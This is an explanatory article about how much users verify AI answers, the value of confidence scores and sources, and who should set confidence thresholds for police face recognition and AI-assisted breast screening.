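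Ryser and colleagues' participants knew L and k roughly but had to guess c. Several asked for a confidence score, which could supply it. By this calculation, a score would make the most difference at moderate stakes, because people can skip the check at low stakes even if the score is fairly low, and should check at high stakes even if the score is 99%.

Without a score, users must rely on how an answer reads, which Steyvers and colleagues found to be a poor guide. Ryser and colleagues nonetheless advise users to trust their intuition when an answer seems implausible, especially if they can't check it, but warn that intuition can also create false confidence. They cite Steyvers and colleagues for the view that language models cannot reliably indicate their own uncertainty. That is true of the models' prose but less true of their token probabilities.

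People may also check less than they say. Some participants who claimed to check everything also said they used the model's summaries without checking them. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked AI-generated content, and only 27% in Germany. They also cite a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it, close to the 62% in their own survey who checked only some answers or none. The three surveys asked different questions, so these comparisons are rough.

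The participants were also not typical of all users. Ryser and colleagues recruited them through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail, and 82% already knew that language models sometimes invent facts. Some of the others lost trust when they saw an example in the survey. One wrote that every answer they had ever received now made them feel insecure.

When participants suggested improvements, they asked for sources more often than for scores. One in five wanted the model to cite its sources consistently, and 16% wanted clear warnings about its uncertainty. Unlike a score, a source lets a user check a claim. However, dermatologists working with CORA found it harder to reject a wrong answer when they thought a source supported it.

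### Who should set the threshold

Amazon has suggested that governments could decide how confident a face-recognition system must be before police use its results. AWS quotes Wood as calling this "a very reasonable idea". A legal minimum of 99% would be simple to state and would rule out Washington County's practice of returning five faces regardless of their scores.

But a fixed figure would not keep the error rate constant. POGO explains that each company's scale is specific to its own system, so 99% on one may correspond to a lower figure on another. The number of false matches also grows with the size of the database. Updates can change what a score means, too. During the German screening study, which lasted less than two years, Vara updated its software ten times and the AI models within it three times.

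A rule could instead cap a system's error rate at the threshold an agency uses. POGO recommends that an independent body test face-recognition systems before police use them, under different field conditions and on different groups of people. It also wants the law to require human review and limit how much weight a match carries as evidence, and wants police to disclose their thresholds. Disclosure would help defendants contest a match, because they can't tell from the match alone whether the program required a similarity of 80% or 99%.

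In German breast screening, a binding guideline requires two radiologists to read every examination, so a confident "normal" tag cannot decide a case by itself. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define when AI may replace one of these readers. Such a guideline would need to cover the confidence threshold for a "normal" tag as well as the software, because changing the threshold changes how many examinations with cancer are tagged normal and not checked by a radiologist.
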